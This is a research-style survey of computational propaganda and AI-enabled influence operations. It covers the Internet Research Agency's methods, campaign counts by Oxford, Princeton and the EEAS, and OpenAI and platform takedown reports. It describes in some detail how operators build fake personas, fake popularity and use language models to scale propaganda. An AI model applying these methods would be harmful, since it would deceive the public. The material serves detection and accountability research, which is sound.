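# Computational propaganda and AI-enabled political manipulation online: scale, trends and the case for studying it

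## What computational propaganda is and how a campaign works

Computational propaganda is the use of algorithms, automation and human curation on digital media to manipulate public opinion. It includes networks of automated accounts that push a slogan into a site's trending topics, offices of paid writers who pose as ordinary citizens and, more recently, generative AI that writes the posts. Governments, political parties, lobbyists, commercial firms and private individuals use it, some against foreign populations and some against their own. It became a general concern in 2016, the year of the Brexit referendum in the United Kingdom and of a US presidential election in which a Russian company ran a large network of accounts that posed as Americans.

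### The term and its neighbours

Computational propaganda got its academic meaning from two communication scholars, Woolley and Howard. *Political Communication, Computational Propaganda, and Autonomous Agents* (Woolley and Howard, 2016) defined it as an "assemblage of social media platforms, autonomous agents, and big data" used to influence public opinion. *Computational Propaganda Worldwide* (Woolley and Howard, 2017) added people to the definition, describing the use of algorithms, automation and human curation to distribute misleading information on purpose over social networks. Their team's case studies in nine countries suggest why the addition matters. In Taiwan, for instance, the team found that propaganda from mainland China was heavily coordinated but not fully automated, and Woolley and Howard judged bots and human posters working together to be the most powerful form. *The Global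 Disinformation Order* (Bradshaw and Howard, 2019) widened the definition to the use of algorithms, automation and big data "to shape public life". Taken literally, that would cover a good deal of honest campaigning, so the 2017 definition is more useful.

Propaganda is much older than computing. In *Computational Propaganda and Political Big Data* (2017), Bolsover and Howard described it as communication that deliberately misrepresents symbols and appeals to emotion and prejudice, bypassing rational thought, to achieve its creator's goal. In their account, the internet ended the near-monopoly that states and large institutions had on propaganda, made it possible for foreign governments to intervene in another country's politics, and let states use anonymity to pass off their own messages as someone else's.

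Propaganda in this sense differs from misinformation and disinformation, which are often called propaganda too. Misinformation is false information shared without intent to harm, such as a wrong polling date forwarded in good faith. Disinformation is deliberately false. Propaganda can rest on true or false claims, as *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection* (Da San Martino, Cresci and colleagues, 2020) points out. The survey lists 18 techniques, including loaded language, flag-waving, whataboutism (answering a charge by accusing the accuser of hypocrisy) and the black-and-white fallacy (presenting two options as the only ones). Most of these techniques also work with accurate, carefully selected facts.

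A true statement can also deceive through its source. In one Ghanaian campaign with Russian backing, the most retweeted post linked to a video of police in Phoenix, Arizona, using a Taser on a Black man who was holding his baby. The deception lay in who was posting and why, so it did not depend on the video being fake. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Georgetown University, Stanford and the AI company OpenAI, therefore defines an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience, whether the message is true or false and whoever sends it. This definition separates such operations from open political advertising. A party that buys an advertisement in its own name may exaggerate or lie, but the viewer knows who is speaking. Running the same advertisement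 through an invented citizens' group would be an influence operation.

### Accounts, operators and targets

A bot is an account whose posting is wholly or largely automated. Many bots are harmless, such as those that deliver news or weather warnings. Political bots inflate a candidate's follower count, repeat the candidate's posts, attack opponents or drown out activists' conversations. Woolley and Howard observe that one person with enough of these bots can create the illusion of a large consensus. A sockpuppet is a false identity that poses as an independent user, and either a person or a program may run it. Journalists usually call a person who is paid to run one a paid troll, and an operation that employs many such people a troll farm. These categories overlap because some operators automate an account's routine posting and take over when somebody replies.

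Social media companies police much of this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning accounts that work together while concealing who runs them or that they are connected. Because the category is defined by conduct, a company can remove a network without deciding whether its posts were true. The European Union uses the term foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) for manipulative, intentional and coordinated activity by foreign actors and their proxies. This definition excludes governments that deceive their own citizens, which is a large omission. In 2020, for example, Facebook suspended fake personas that it linked to Brazilian lawmakers and to President Jair Bolsonaro and two of his sons. In 2021 Twitter removed a network supporting Tanzania's government, whose operators had filed false copyright complaints against activists' accounts. Goldstein and colleagues, who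 describe both cases, note that research and public attention focus mostly on foreign campaigns, although many commentators find domestic ones more worrying.

### One campaign in order: the Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg that the businessman Yevgeniy Prigozhin funded and directed. The second volume of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, published in October 2019, describes its work in detail. The Committee concluded that the Russian government had tasked and supported the Agency's effort to damage Hillary Clinton's candidacy and help Donald Trump's, which Moscow denied. Russian operators had by then practised on domestic opponents for about a decade. Much of what is publicly known about the Agency's offices comes from a 2018 US indictment and from former employees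 who spoke to journalists. Some of those employees had worked on Russian-language material, so the American desk may have differed in detail from what they described.

**Building accounts.** By April 2014 the Agency had set up a department focused solely on the US population, which grew to more than 80 employees by July 2016. In June 2014 two employees toured at least nine American states to gather intelligence, equipped with cameras, SIM cards and disposable phones. According to one former employee, staff had to read tens of thousands of comments by American users to learn how they argued. Staff then created personas, such as a conservative Southerner or a liberal activist. A proxy service hid each computer's location, day and night shifts followed American time zones, and managers circulated lists of US holidays so that the personas would appear to observe them.

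**Making content.** Employees received daily "technical tasks", each with a news item, some background and the conclusion their comments should reach. According to documents leaked in 2014, each writer had to maintain six Facebook accounts, with at least three posts a day, and ten Twitter accounts, with 50 tweets a day. Managers fined writers who missed these quotas or recycled old posts. Most of the output was innocuous because it was meant to make the personas believable and attract an audience. For example, the Facebook page "Army of Jesus", which had over 216,000 followers, posted devotional messages through the last days of October 2016. On 1 November it posted a claim, in capitals, that Clinton approved of removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance, and the next day it resumed posting devotional messages.

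This habit makes it hard to infer the Agency's aims from post counts. Only about 6 percent of its tweets, 7 percent of its Facebook posts and 18 percent of its Instagram posts mentioned either candidate by name. The Senate Intelligence Committee argued that such counts mislead, since the harmless majority of posts existed to carry the occasional "payload". This is a fair argument for a page like "Army of Jesus", but it is less needed for the rest, because much of the Agency's material had a political purpose without naming a candidate. Its favourite subject was race, and it targeted no group of Americans more than Black Americans, some of whom it urged not to vote.

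**Posting.** The Agency's staff produced over 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets of their own. The Agency bought only about 3,400 advertisements, for some $100,000 over two years, though early press coverage focused on them. It belonged to a wider project with a budget of more than $1.25 million a month, which also paid for operations inside Russia and in other countries.

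**Faking popularity.** A new persona has no audience. Readers take activity as a sign of interest, and ranking algorithms use it as one, so the Agency generated the activity itself. One employee, Ludmila Savchuk, had to write five political posts, ten nonpolitical posts and 150 to 200 comments on colleagues' posts each shift. On Twitter, the Agency ran hand-made American personas and a separate network of bots that amplified existing content, according to *Mueller Report Roundup* (2019), a digest of the US special counsel's findings by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). One persona, supposedly a Trump supporter in Texas, had 70,000 followers.

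The campaign benefited most when real people spread its material. Roger Stone, Michael McFaul and Sean Hannity, who have little in common politically, all shared Agency material without knowing its origin. News outlets quoted its tweets as the reactions of real Americans. *The Twitter Exploit* (2018), a University of Wisconsin study, searched 33 major US outlets for Agency tweets and showed that the accounts reached professional journalism. The Agency also recruited people for offline activities. Operatives organised a series of "Florida Goes Trump" rallies and paid participants to portray Clinton in a cage on a flatbed truck. They paid a Black activist about $700 to teach 12 self-defence classes in a park. In Houston, they called both a protest and a counter-protest outside the same Islamic centre.

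The Agency's Instagram activity rose by 238 percent after Election Day, and within weeks the Agency had promoted rallies in New York both for and against the president-elect. Researchers have used exposure and survey data to study who saw its posts and whether the posts changed any votes.

### Actors, behaviour, content, and a forecast

Researchers commonly classify campaigns like this one using the ABC framework, which Camille François set out in 2019. The letters stand for actors (who is really behind the accounts), behaviour (the techniques they use) and content (the material they spread). In the Agency's case, the actor was a Russian company posing as American, the behaviour ranged from the use of proxies to bot amplification, and the content from Bible verses to attacks on Clinton. Investigators look at all three because any one of them may be genuine. For example, real activists may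 use deceptive automation, and a hired network may amplify a post that an ordinary citizen wrote sincerely.

In January 2023 Goldstein and colleagues used the framework to forecast what large language models (LLMs) would change. An LLM is an AI model that is trained on large amounts of text and can write, translate and classify text. The forecast grew out of an October 2021 workshop with 30 experts on AI, influence operations and policy. It considered GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, and models of similar strength.

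They expected cheaper text to draw more actors, and more kinds of actors, into propaganda. There were already small precedents. One researcher had trained a freely available model on posts from the forum 4chan, then used it to publish more than 30,000 posts there. A medical student had submitted comments written by GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, to a public consultation in Idaho, and volunteers could not tell them from human ones. They also expected propaganda-for-hire firms to grow. An AI company would find it hard to shut these firms out because they often look like ordinary marketing companies, which have legitimate uses for a language model.

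The forecasters expected operators' behaviour to change partly through larger-scale use of old methods. Operators often try a message on one platform before spreading it to others, and cheaper text could let them try many more. New methods might include separate articles for each combination of reader characteristics, which no human staff could manage, and chatbots that argue with a target one to one. Personal tailoring would be worth the effort only if it made the text persuasive enough, and the forecasters left that question open.

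On content, they expected better prose from propagandists who do not know their target's language or culture. The Agency's pay scale suggests what that knowledge used to cost. English-language trolls could earn up to 65,000 roubles a month, while another employee received about 45,000. They also expected propaganda to become harder to discover. "Copypasta", the same text pasted across many accounts, had often exposed bot networks, but a model can word the same message differently every time. Copying could also expose longer articles. A Syrian news site that Russian military intelligence ran as a front was exposed when an editor elsewhere noticed that articles under its invented journalists' names plagiarised one another.

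Behind much of this lies a calculation about cost. Suppose that a worker earns *w* an hour and can write *H* posts in that time, or review *R* posts that a model has drafted. Suppose also that a fraction *p* of the drafts are usable and that each draft costs *c* to generate. Then *n* posts cost *nw/H* if people write them. With a model, someone must generate and review *n/p* drafts to obtain *n* good ones, at a cost of (*n/p*)(*c* + *w/R*). When *c* is close to zero, the model is cheaper as long as

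*R/H* > 1/*p*.

If one draft in five is usable, the model saves time only when a reviewer can read more than five drafts in the time it takes to write one post. Savchuk's quota works out to between 14 and 18 items an hour over the Agency's 12-hour shifts. At that writing speed, a reviewer would have to spend less than 40 to 50 seconds on each draft for the model to save time.

Goldstein and colleagues called the exercise "inherently speculative". They had high confidence only that language models would be useful for influence operations. How widely propagandists adopted them would depend on when easy tools for generating text reached the public, whether states invested in their own models, and whether governments or industries formed norms against such use. CyberScoop reported that, at the time of publication, nobody had deployed large language models in an influence campaign.

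## Counts of campaigns by researchers and governments

People who run influence operations hide them, so nobody has a complete list that would show whether they are becoming more common. Three organisations have kept partial counts over several years. A team at the Oxford Internet Institute counted countries with organised manipulation. A group at Princeton University counted covert campaigns by governments, mostly against other countries. The European External Action Service (EEAS), the European Union's diplomatic service, counts individual incidents of foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). The Oxford figure rose every year, the Princeton group found few new foreign campaigns after 2018, and the EEAS total fell and then rose slightly. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the three teams counted different things.

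### Oxford's inventory of countries

The Oxford team looked for cyber troops, its term for government or party actors "tasked with manipulating public opinion online". It counted a country if at least one government agency or political party there used social media in this way. Bradshaw and Howard reported 28 such countries for 2017, 48 for 2018 and 70 for 2019. *Industrialized Disinformation* (Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard, 2021) reported 81 for 2020. No later edition seems to have appeared, so the series does not cover the years in which LLMs came into general use.

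The team first searched a news database and three search engines for news reports containing words such as "troll", "sock puppet" and "psyops", scored each article for credibility, and threw out content farms and hyper-partisan blogs. Research assistants then read government, academic and think-tank reports and wrote short country case studies, which experts checked. This is a sound way to establish that organised manipulation exists in a country, but it gives little idea of how much there is, since a country with one offending party counts as much as China. Bradshaw and colleagues list the United States, for example, and one of the cases they cite is Michael Bloomberg's campaign for the Democratic presidential nomination, which used fake Twitter accounts and hired hundreds of operators to amplify his support.

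The count is almost certainly too low, as Bradshaw and colleagues acknowledge. They used sources in eight languages and had translation help for eight more countries. For another 35, including China, India, Brazil and Indonesia, they relied on reporting in English. Even if the count is too low every year, it may overstate growth. Journalists paid far more attention to online manipulation after 2016, and a method that starts from news articles will find more countries when there are more articles, even if nothing in those countries has changed. The team also widened its criteria slightly in 2020 by including state-funded media among government agencies, which may have added some countries by itself.

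The list grew by 20 countries, then by 22, then by 11. The smaller last increase does not show that manipulation was levelling off, because the best-documented countries tend to be listed first, and the count stays the same when operators in a listed country double their output.

According to the University of Oxford's *Social media manipulation by political actors an industrial scale problem* (2021), the university's team found organised campaigns in each of the 81 countries it surveyed, up 15 percent in a year. This publicity made the result sound stronger than it was. The 81 countries were those where the team found evidence of campaigns, so the proportion had to be 100 percent. The 15 percent increase was in the number of countries on that list.

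### Princeton's dataset of campaigns

The Princeton group of Martin, Shapiro and Nedashkovskaya used a narrower definition in *Recent Trends in Online Foreign Influence Efforts* (2019). They defined a foreign influence effort as a coordinated campaign by one state to affect a specific aspect of politics in another, through media channels including social media, with content designed to look as if it came from the target country. This excludes open propaganda, even when it is false. For example, they left out the falsehoods that Russian state-funded media published in 2016 about a NATO operation in Estonia, because nobody had tried to pass the stories off as Estonian.

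Martin and colleagues examined 463 news stories, along with academic work, and listed 93 candidate efforts. One author and two student assistants reviewed each candidate, and 53 met the criteria, each with at least three sources. These 53 efforts targeted 24 countries between 2013 and 2018. Russia conducted 72 percent of them, and 38 percent targeted the United States. Martin and colleagues call the total a lower bound because they could have missed reports in languages they did not read, and some efforts may have gone entirely unnoticed.

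The researchers count each combination of attacker, target and political goal as one effort, so one organisation can account for several entries. Russian efforts against the United States alone come to 14. The researchers classified about two thirds of the efforts as attempts to damage somebody's reputation and over half as attempts to win people to one side of an issue. They classified only 15 percent as attempts to push opinion towards the extremes, although polarisation is often said to be the main aim. Roughly half of all the efforts used automation.

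A year later, *Trends in Online Influence Efforts Version 2* (Martin, Shapiro and Ilhardt, 2020) extended the data to 2019. It counted 76 foreign efforts against 30 countries and added 20 domestic ones, in which governments had targeted their own citizens. *Online Political Manipulation Efforts Persist in Russia, China, and the Middle East* (Princeton School of Public and International Affairs, 2020) describes the 23 additional foreign efforts as new, but this means new to the dataset, not necessarily begun in 2019. *Political Influence Through Social Media Is Growing, But Slowly* (Shapiro, Martin and Ilhardt, 2020) reported that only three efforts had started in 2019, all of them Russian, compared with eight Russian ones in 2018. About 20 of the 23 must therefore have begun earlier, and the first search missed them.

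A low figure for the latest year may be unreliable, since some efforts that began in 2019 were presumably still undiscovered in the summer of 2020. The next version of the data reduces this concern. Martin, Shapiro and Ilhardt (2023), in *Introducing the Online Political Influence Efforts dataset*, extended the count to early 2021 and found 78 foreign and 25 domestic efforts, an increase of two in the foreign total. If the team had missed many campaigns from 2019, more of them would probably have surfaced by then.

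Few new campaigns need not mean a quiet year. Shapiro and colleagues published their low figure for 2019 a week after the director of the FBI had testified that Russia was using social media, state outlets and fake online journals to damage Joe Biden's candidacy. The efforts in the original data lasted 2.2 years on average, so most of those running in a given year had started in an earlier one. If conditions are steady,

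efforts under way = starts per year × average duration in years.

About 70 percent of the first 53 efforts began between 2015 and 2017, or about 12 a year. At that rate, about 26 would be under way at any time. At three starts a year, fewer than seven would be under way, but the number would take a couple of years to fall to that level.

According to CREST's *Disinformation* (2025), a British research centre's summary of a talk Shapiro gave on 16 October 2025, online influence efforts peaked in 2018, only China and Russia still launch new operations, and most states now concentrate on domestic influence. In the published figures, the number of new efforts was already falling by 2018, so the peak presumably refers to efforts under way. The claims about the present go beyond the published article, whose data stop in early 2021. They deserve some weight because Shapiro has run the count for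 years, but the summary gives no cases that others could check.

China's place in the count has changed. In 2019, Martin and colleagues were puzzled that a government with such a large domestic propaganda apparatus did so little of this kind of work abroad. They suggested that the apparatus was hard to redeploy because Chinese citizens used different platforms from Westerners, or that Beijing wanted to avoid the international reaction. Their 2020 update already pointed to a broad campaign, running since 2017, aimed at the Chinese diaspora in several countries.

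### The European Union's incidents

EEAS counts incidents, which are much smaller than campaigns. It defines an incident as an action by one or more actors who pursue specific objectives and intend to deceive, and several related incidents may belong to one campaign. In a simple case, somebody uploads a forged document to a new website, fake accounts link to it, larger accounts share those posts, and better-known sites then report on the apparent discussion.

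EEAS (2023) piloted the method on 100 incidents from October to December 2022. Three larger counts followed in EEAS (2024), in the report summarised in EEAS's *Inside the infrastructure of Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI) operations* (2025), and in EEAS (2026). In these reports, a channel is a website or a social media account, page or group.

| Report | Period covered | Incidents | Incidents involving AI | Channels |
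|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 1 December 2022 to 30 November 2023 | 750 | fewer than 20 | about 4,000 |
| March 2025 | 2024 | 505 | 41 | about 38,000 |
| March 2026 | 1 January to 31 December 2025 | 540 | 147 | about 10,500 |

The totals are a poor measure of growth. In its 2024 report, the EEAS wrote that its cases had almost doubled from the year before, mainly because a common method had made its detection better targeted. If detection capacity explains that rise, the drop of a third the following year and the 7 percent increase in 2025 are not evidence that attacks declined and then recovered. The introduction to the 2026 report describes attacks as increasing in frequency, but an extra 35 incidents cannot support that claim, because the size of the sample depends on the analysts' time.

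The average number of channels per incident was about 5 in 2023, 75 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. Swings this large suggest that the number depends heavily on which networks the analysts happened to map and how much data they could get, though operators may also have changed their habits, and a single bot network can add thousands of accounts to one incident.

AI is the one item in the series that shows a large change, and it rewards a closer look. Incidents involving AI rose from 41 to 147, or by 259 percent. That ratio of 3.59 is the product of two others:

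147/41 = (540/505) × (27.2%/8.1%) ≈ 1.07 × 3.35.

Nearly all of the increase comes from analysts finding AI in a larger share of incidents, rather than from the larger sample. Incidents without AI fell from 464 to 393. This is what one would expect if operators had adopted AI for work they were already doing, though a sample of this kind cannot rule out that AI also led to new work.

In the EEAS data, the share of incidents involving AI is a better guide than the total number of incidents. If EEAS can process only about 500 incidents a year, its total will stay near 500 whatever operators do, while the proportion involving AI can still change. That proportion reflects changes in operators' use of AI only if analysts choose cases in the same way each year and remain equally good at spotting AI, and neither is certain. Interest in AI grew, and analysts who look for cloned voices will find more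 of them. The definition may also have changed. The 2024 report refers to cases with "AI-generated media", whereas the 2026 report includes any use of AI to produce or distribute content, from synthetic voices to automatic translation. A few busy operations could raise the share too. EEAS estimates that Operation Overload, which impersonates news outlets and other organisations in fake videos and uses voice cloning, made over 700 videos in 2025.

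Even so, it would take a lot of such bias to produce the whole increase, from below 3 percent in 2023 to 8 percent in 2024 and 27 percent in 2025. Some of the evidence also does not depend on sampling. EEAS describes a group of about twelve websites, known as Falsos Amigos, that rewrote and translated articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN to pass them off as original reporting. The operators left AI prompts and error messages on the pages, and the names of some of the sites' icon files contained the instructions given to an image generator.

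Greater use of AI did not bring much more attention. In the 2026 report, EEAS judged that much of the AI material was poor, that its makers preferred quantity to quality, and that organic engagement (reactions from real users) stayed low. Its assessment of Storm-1516, a Russia-aligned network, is hard to follow. EEAS cites the network's AI videos as an example of fakes that average viewers easily recognise, but elsewhere calls Storm-1516 the only operation it mapped that could generate organic engagement, with its content averaging between 5,000 and 4 million views. Perhaps the AI videos did badly and the network's other content did well. Storm-1516 also uses contracted influencers and staged footage, so its success is weak evidence for or against the effectiveness of AI.

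In a disclaimer in its 2026 report, EEAS describes the data as a "selective, time-bound sample" and does not claim that they represent overall activity or trends. Of the instances that EEAS recorded in 2025, 88 percent were on X. EEAS attributes this to the bot networks on X, the ease of creating fake accounts there, and the fact that data from X are easier to obtain, since most large platforms restrict access. In the 2023 sample, Telegram had 496 recorded uses and X had 452. A campaign that moved from X to a platform that restricts data access might appear in these figures to have stopped.

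The sample is also small compared with the amount of material published. EEAS recorded about 43,000 pieces of content in 2025. It estimates that Portal Kombat, a network of websites that spreads pro-Russian stories in many languages, published some 10,000 articles a day, a rate that would match EEAS's total for the year in little more than four days.

EEAS's counts also depend on where it looks. The events that set off the most incidents in its 2023 sample included the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October, the coup in Niger, and a speech by Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, at the conference where the service presented its first FIMI report. The speech was a much smaller event than the other two, but Borrell's own staff would have watched it closely. EEAS has a mandate to counter foreign manipulation and is itself one of the targets, so it has both expert knowledge and an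 interest in the threat being taken seriously.

### Why the counts disagree

The three methods would count Operation Overload differently. In 2025 the operation added Poland, Romania, Moldova and Armenia to its targets, and EEAS could count each burst of videos as several incidents. Oxford's list would not change, because it already included Russia. The Princeton researchers would first need evidence that a state was behind the operation, which EEAS describes as aligned with Russia but does not attribute. With that evidence, they might record a few new combinations of attacker, target and goal, or perhaps only one. They can enter a campaign that spreads common content across many countries once, with "multiple" as its target. Two of their first 53 efforts were aimed at several countries at once, compared with nine of the 23 added in 2020. A shift toward such campaigns lowers the number of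 efforts without reducing the number of countries attacked.

Whether a count covers foreign or domestic manipulation matters even more. Bradshaw and colleagues found that in 2020 government agencies manipulated opinion online in 62 countries and parties or politicians did so in 61, with much of this aimed at voters at home. The Princeton group's update listed only 20 domestic efforts, in 18 countries. Governments mostly used them to suppress dissent, as in Vietnam, where a military unit called Task Force 47 worked to discredit opposition views online. The counts differ partly because Shapiro and colleagues required a direct connection to a government or ruling party. They left out India's two largest parties, which have long used influence operations, because parties in a democracy do not necessarily represent the state. The rest of the gap may be due to a lack of evidence. Martin and colleagues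 suspected in 2019 that there was little evidence on domestic efforts because reporters and investigators had concentrated on foreign ones. EEAS does not count domestic manipulation. If Shapiro is right that most states have turned to targeting their own populations, foreign counts could stay flat or fall while total manipulation rose.

Each team can also count only the campaigns that somebody has investigated. Of the efforts in the first Princeton dataset, 83 percent used Twitter and half used Facebook, but Martin and colleagues warned that both platforms might be over-represented because they had released so much data on Russian activity. A team that collects cases of election interference reports in *Countering foreign influence on elections and democracy requires more—not less—research*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that experts can reliably attribute operations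 in only a handful of countries, most of them Western. An operation in a country without local investigators may never enter any of the counts. One that investigators find but cannot trace to a state will appear in the EEAS figures but not in Princeton's. This would have applied to many cases in 2025, when EEAS left 65 percent of its incidents unattributed, though it said they showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks.

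### Which claims of growth hold up

Researchers documented organised manipulation in many more countries in 2020 than in 2017, and the practice is now clearly widespread. The Oxford method cannot separate new activity from newly reported activity, so it is unknown how much of the increase was real. Some of it probably was, since parties can copy a cheap technique from their rivals.

The growth of a market for manipulation has somewhat better support. Bradshaw and colleagues found private firms running campaigns for political actors in 9 countries in 2017, 21 in 2018, 25 in 2019 and 48 in 2020, and traced almost $60 million in such contracts since 2009. Shapiro and colleagues independently identified the use of hired firms as a trend. One such firm was Smaat, a Saudi marketing company that worked for Coca-Cola, Toyota and the Saudi government, and whose fake accounts mixed advertising with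 political messages. The two teams shared some evidence, however, as both cite the Israeli firm Archimedes Group, whose accounts Facebook removed in 2019. Researchers will also learn of more firms as social media companies announce more takedowns, so the contracts are stronger evidence than the rate of increase.

Hired firms also complicate the claim that new foreign operations have declined since 2018. A government that pays a marketing company, which then pays local writers, is harder to identify than one that runs its own office. Martin and colleagues had noticed a shift from identified companies to unknown actors after 2015, and thought that operators might be getting better at hiding. The number of campaigns that researchers can trace to a state would fall if states were giving up, but also if they were using more middlemen. Shapiro and colleagues favoured the first explanation. They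 argued that many governments would like to influence American politics and have the means, so something must be holding them back, possibly an international norm against such interference. The evidence therefore supports a decline reasonably well for covert campaigns that researchers can attribute to a state, but a decline in other campaigns is unproven.

The growth in AI use is the best supported of these claims, at least for the Russian and Chinese operations that EEAS follows. In January 2024 EEAS called AI in this field "an evolution rather than a revolution", and two years later it found AI in more than a quarter of its incidents. There is good reason to trust the direction of this change, but little reason to trust the exact multiple. The claim is also only about how operators work. A count of incidents is almost no help in judging whether they reach more people or produce more in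 total, because one incident can contain any number of messages. An operator who used to post a hundred messages about an election and now posts ten thousand may still appear in the record as one incident, in one campaign, from a country that has been on the list since 2017.

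## Disclosures by platforms and AI companies

The teams that count campaigns rely mostly on news stories and public posts. The companies whose services operators use can see much more. Social media companies have login records and deleted posts, and AI companies have the instructions operators typed into their chatbots. When these companies remove a network, they sometimes publish a report on what they found. These takedown reports are now the main source of knowledge about how operators use AI.

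### How investigators build a report

Several companies often contribute to one case. In August 2024 Microsoft published information about Storm-2035, an Iranian operation with websites that posed as American news outlets, some progressive and some conservative. This helped OpenAI investigate ChatGPT accounts used to write the sites' articles, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation*. OpenAI then shared its own findings, and Meta confirmed that an Instagram account in the network was linked to Iran, according to OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024).

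An AI company's investigators have to connect private prompts with public posts. They search the internet for text that the model produced, and an exact match links the ChatGPT user to the account that posted it. To work out who the user is, they look at the language of the prompts, the hours of activity and any identifying details the user reveals. IP addresses are less useful because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia or China and operators there hide their location. Investigators therefore tend to identify only a country or a type of employer. OpenAI then bans the accounts and usually writes up the case using the ABC framework (actors, behaviour, content), with an added section on impact.

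At an OpenAI forum event, investigators Ben Nimmo and Albert Zhang said they look for deception and hidden coordination, whatever the political opinion involved. They also described using AI agents to speed up their investigations.

### What the social media companies publish

Facebook, now Meta, began announcing takedowns regularly in 2018 and had moved to quarterly threat reports by 2022. These reports typically give a network's country of origin and how many accounts and followers it had. Google has published a quarterly bulletin since 2020, with mostly one-line entries on the YouTube channels it has closed. TikTok publishes similar entries for its own service. Google and TikTok were still publishing in 2025, and Meta was until at least May of that year.

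Twitter used to be the most open of these companies. From October 2018 it released the posts of the accounts it removed, so outsiders could check its conclusions. It stopped adding to this archive after Elon Musk bought the company, now X, in 2022. X still removes networks, including one of 200,000 accounts mentioned in the interview *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). That number is hard to interpret without the posts, since most of the accounts may have had no readers.

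Some of Meta's work now reaches the public through OpenAI. A lead from Meta started the investigation of "No Bell", one of the cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). A ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, was writing articles about African politics to be published under the name Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. Investigators found 53 articles with this byline but no credible evidence that Godsin existed. The accompanying photograph also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

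### Grading how far an operation spread

Follower counts are a poor guide to an operation's reach. An X account called Focus Lens News had 17,000 followers, but it was created under another name in 2014, was used for three days and then posted nothing until mid-2024. OpenAI regarded this as typical of a hijacked account, whose followers had signed up for different content.

OpenAI instead grades its cases on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised in 2020, before joining the company. Category 1 operations stay on one platform and in one community. Category 2 operations are active on several platforms, or in several communities on one platform, but there is little sign that real people spread their content. Category 3 operations reach several communities on several platforms, and Category 4 operations reach the mainstream media. Category 5 requires amplification by celebrities or other prominent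 people, and Category 6 requires a policy change, some other concrete response or a call for violence.

The scale measures what kinds of places an operation reached, not how many people. Two cases from February 2026 show the difference. "Trolling Stone" defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, but some regional news sites published its articles, so OpenAI placed it at the low end of Category 4. "Fish Food" supplied text to accounts around Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One of its tweets had over 150,000 views, but no mainstream outlet picked up the operation's content, so OpenAI placed it in Category 3.

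Fish Food also produced something close to a natural experiment. An operator generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and investigators found six of them, each on a different X account. The least viewed got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The most viewed got more than 2,600 times as many on an account with over 600,000 followers. The sample is small and the tweets were worded differently, but wording is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The operator needed an audience, which a language model cannot generate.

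### OpenAI's reports and a Chinese police official's paperwork

OpenAI published its first takedowns of influence operations in May 2024, including two networks that were already well known. Doppelgänger, a Russian operation, imitates the websites of real news organisations to undermine support for Ukraine. Spamouflage spreads pro-Chinese messages and attacks Beijing's critics across many platforms, and Meta has called it the largest covert operation the company ever disrupted. According to Michigan Public (2024), both used OpenAI's tools to write comments in several languages, and Doppelgänger also used AI to translate articles.

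By October 2024 OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 networks. That figure included hackers and other abusers as well as attempts to influence elections, though the news site SAN presented all of them as election influence in *OpenAI: Cyber actors exploiting ChatGPT to influence elections*. The total, still covering abuse of all kinds, passed 40 by October 2025. Covert influence operations alone came to 30 by October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), which works out at about one a month.

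In the most revealing of these cases, ChatGPT wrote hardly any propaganda. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned a user associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had been asking ChatGPT to polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". In mid-October 2025 the same user had asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the human rights situation in Inner Mongolia and then became prime minister. The plan included sending Japanese politicians complaints from fake foreign residents and accusing Takaichi of far-right sympathies. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user returned with a report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

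Investigators used the hashtags named in the report to find the campaign's posts on X, YouTube, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists. Almost nobody had seen them. No YouTube video had more than four views, and the most viewed image on Pixiv had 108. These posts may not be typical, because the platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, by the user's own estimate. But another of the user's updates also suggests low engagement. Of more than 50,000 posts that one unit had made on over 200 Western platforms, fewer than 150, or less than 0.3 percent, drew more than 300 shares or comments.

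Officials who report to their superiors have reason to exaggerate, so their admissions of failure are more believable than their boasts. They claimed to have 300 operators in one province, equivalent teams in others, thousands of accounts and more than 100 tactics, many meant to silence critics rather than persuade anyone. Operators said they had spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone to suggest that the dissident Jie Lijian was dead, and Voice of America had reported on such a rumour in 2023. They also said they had provoked another critic, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about the replies. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but X had restricted Hui's account, and a search for it brought up impostors. Investigators could not check other claims, such as that operators had posed as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident.

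The number of readers is a poor measure of whether this kind of work succeeds. A fake death notice that a hundred people see fails as propaganda, but it may do what its makers wanted if the dissident it names is one of the hundred.

### A campaign against data centres

In June 2026 OpenAI was itself among the targets. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. The first, "Data Center Bandwagon", probably belonged to a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. Its staff posed as Americans and posted comments and comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, with links to genuine related news stories. The second, "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons attacking US trade policy, with instructions to draw President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. It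 had ties to fake X accounts that claimed their ChatGPT data had been stolen.

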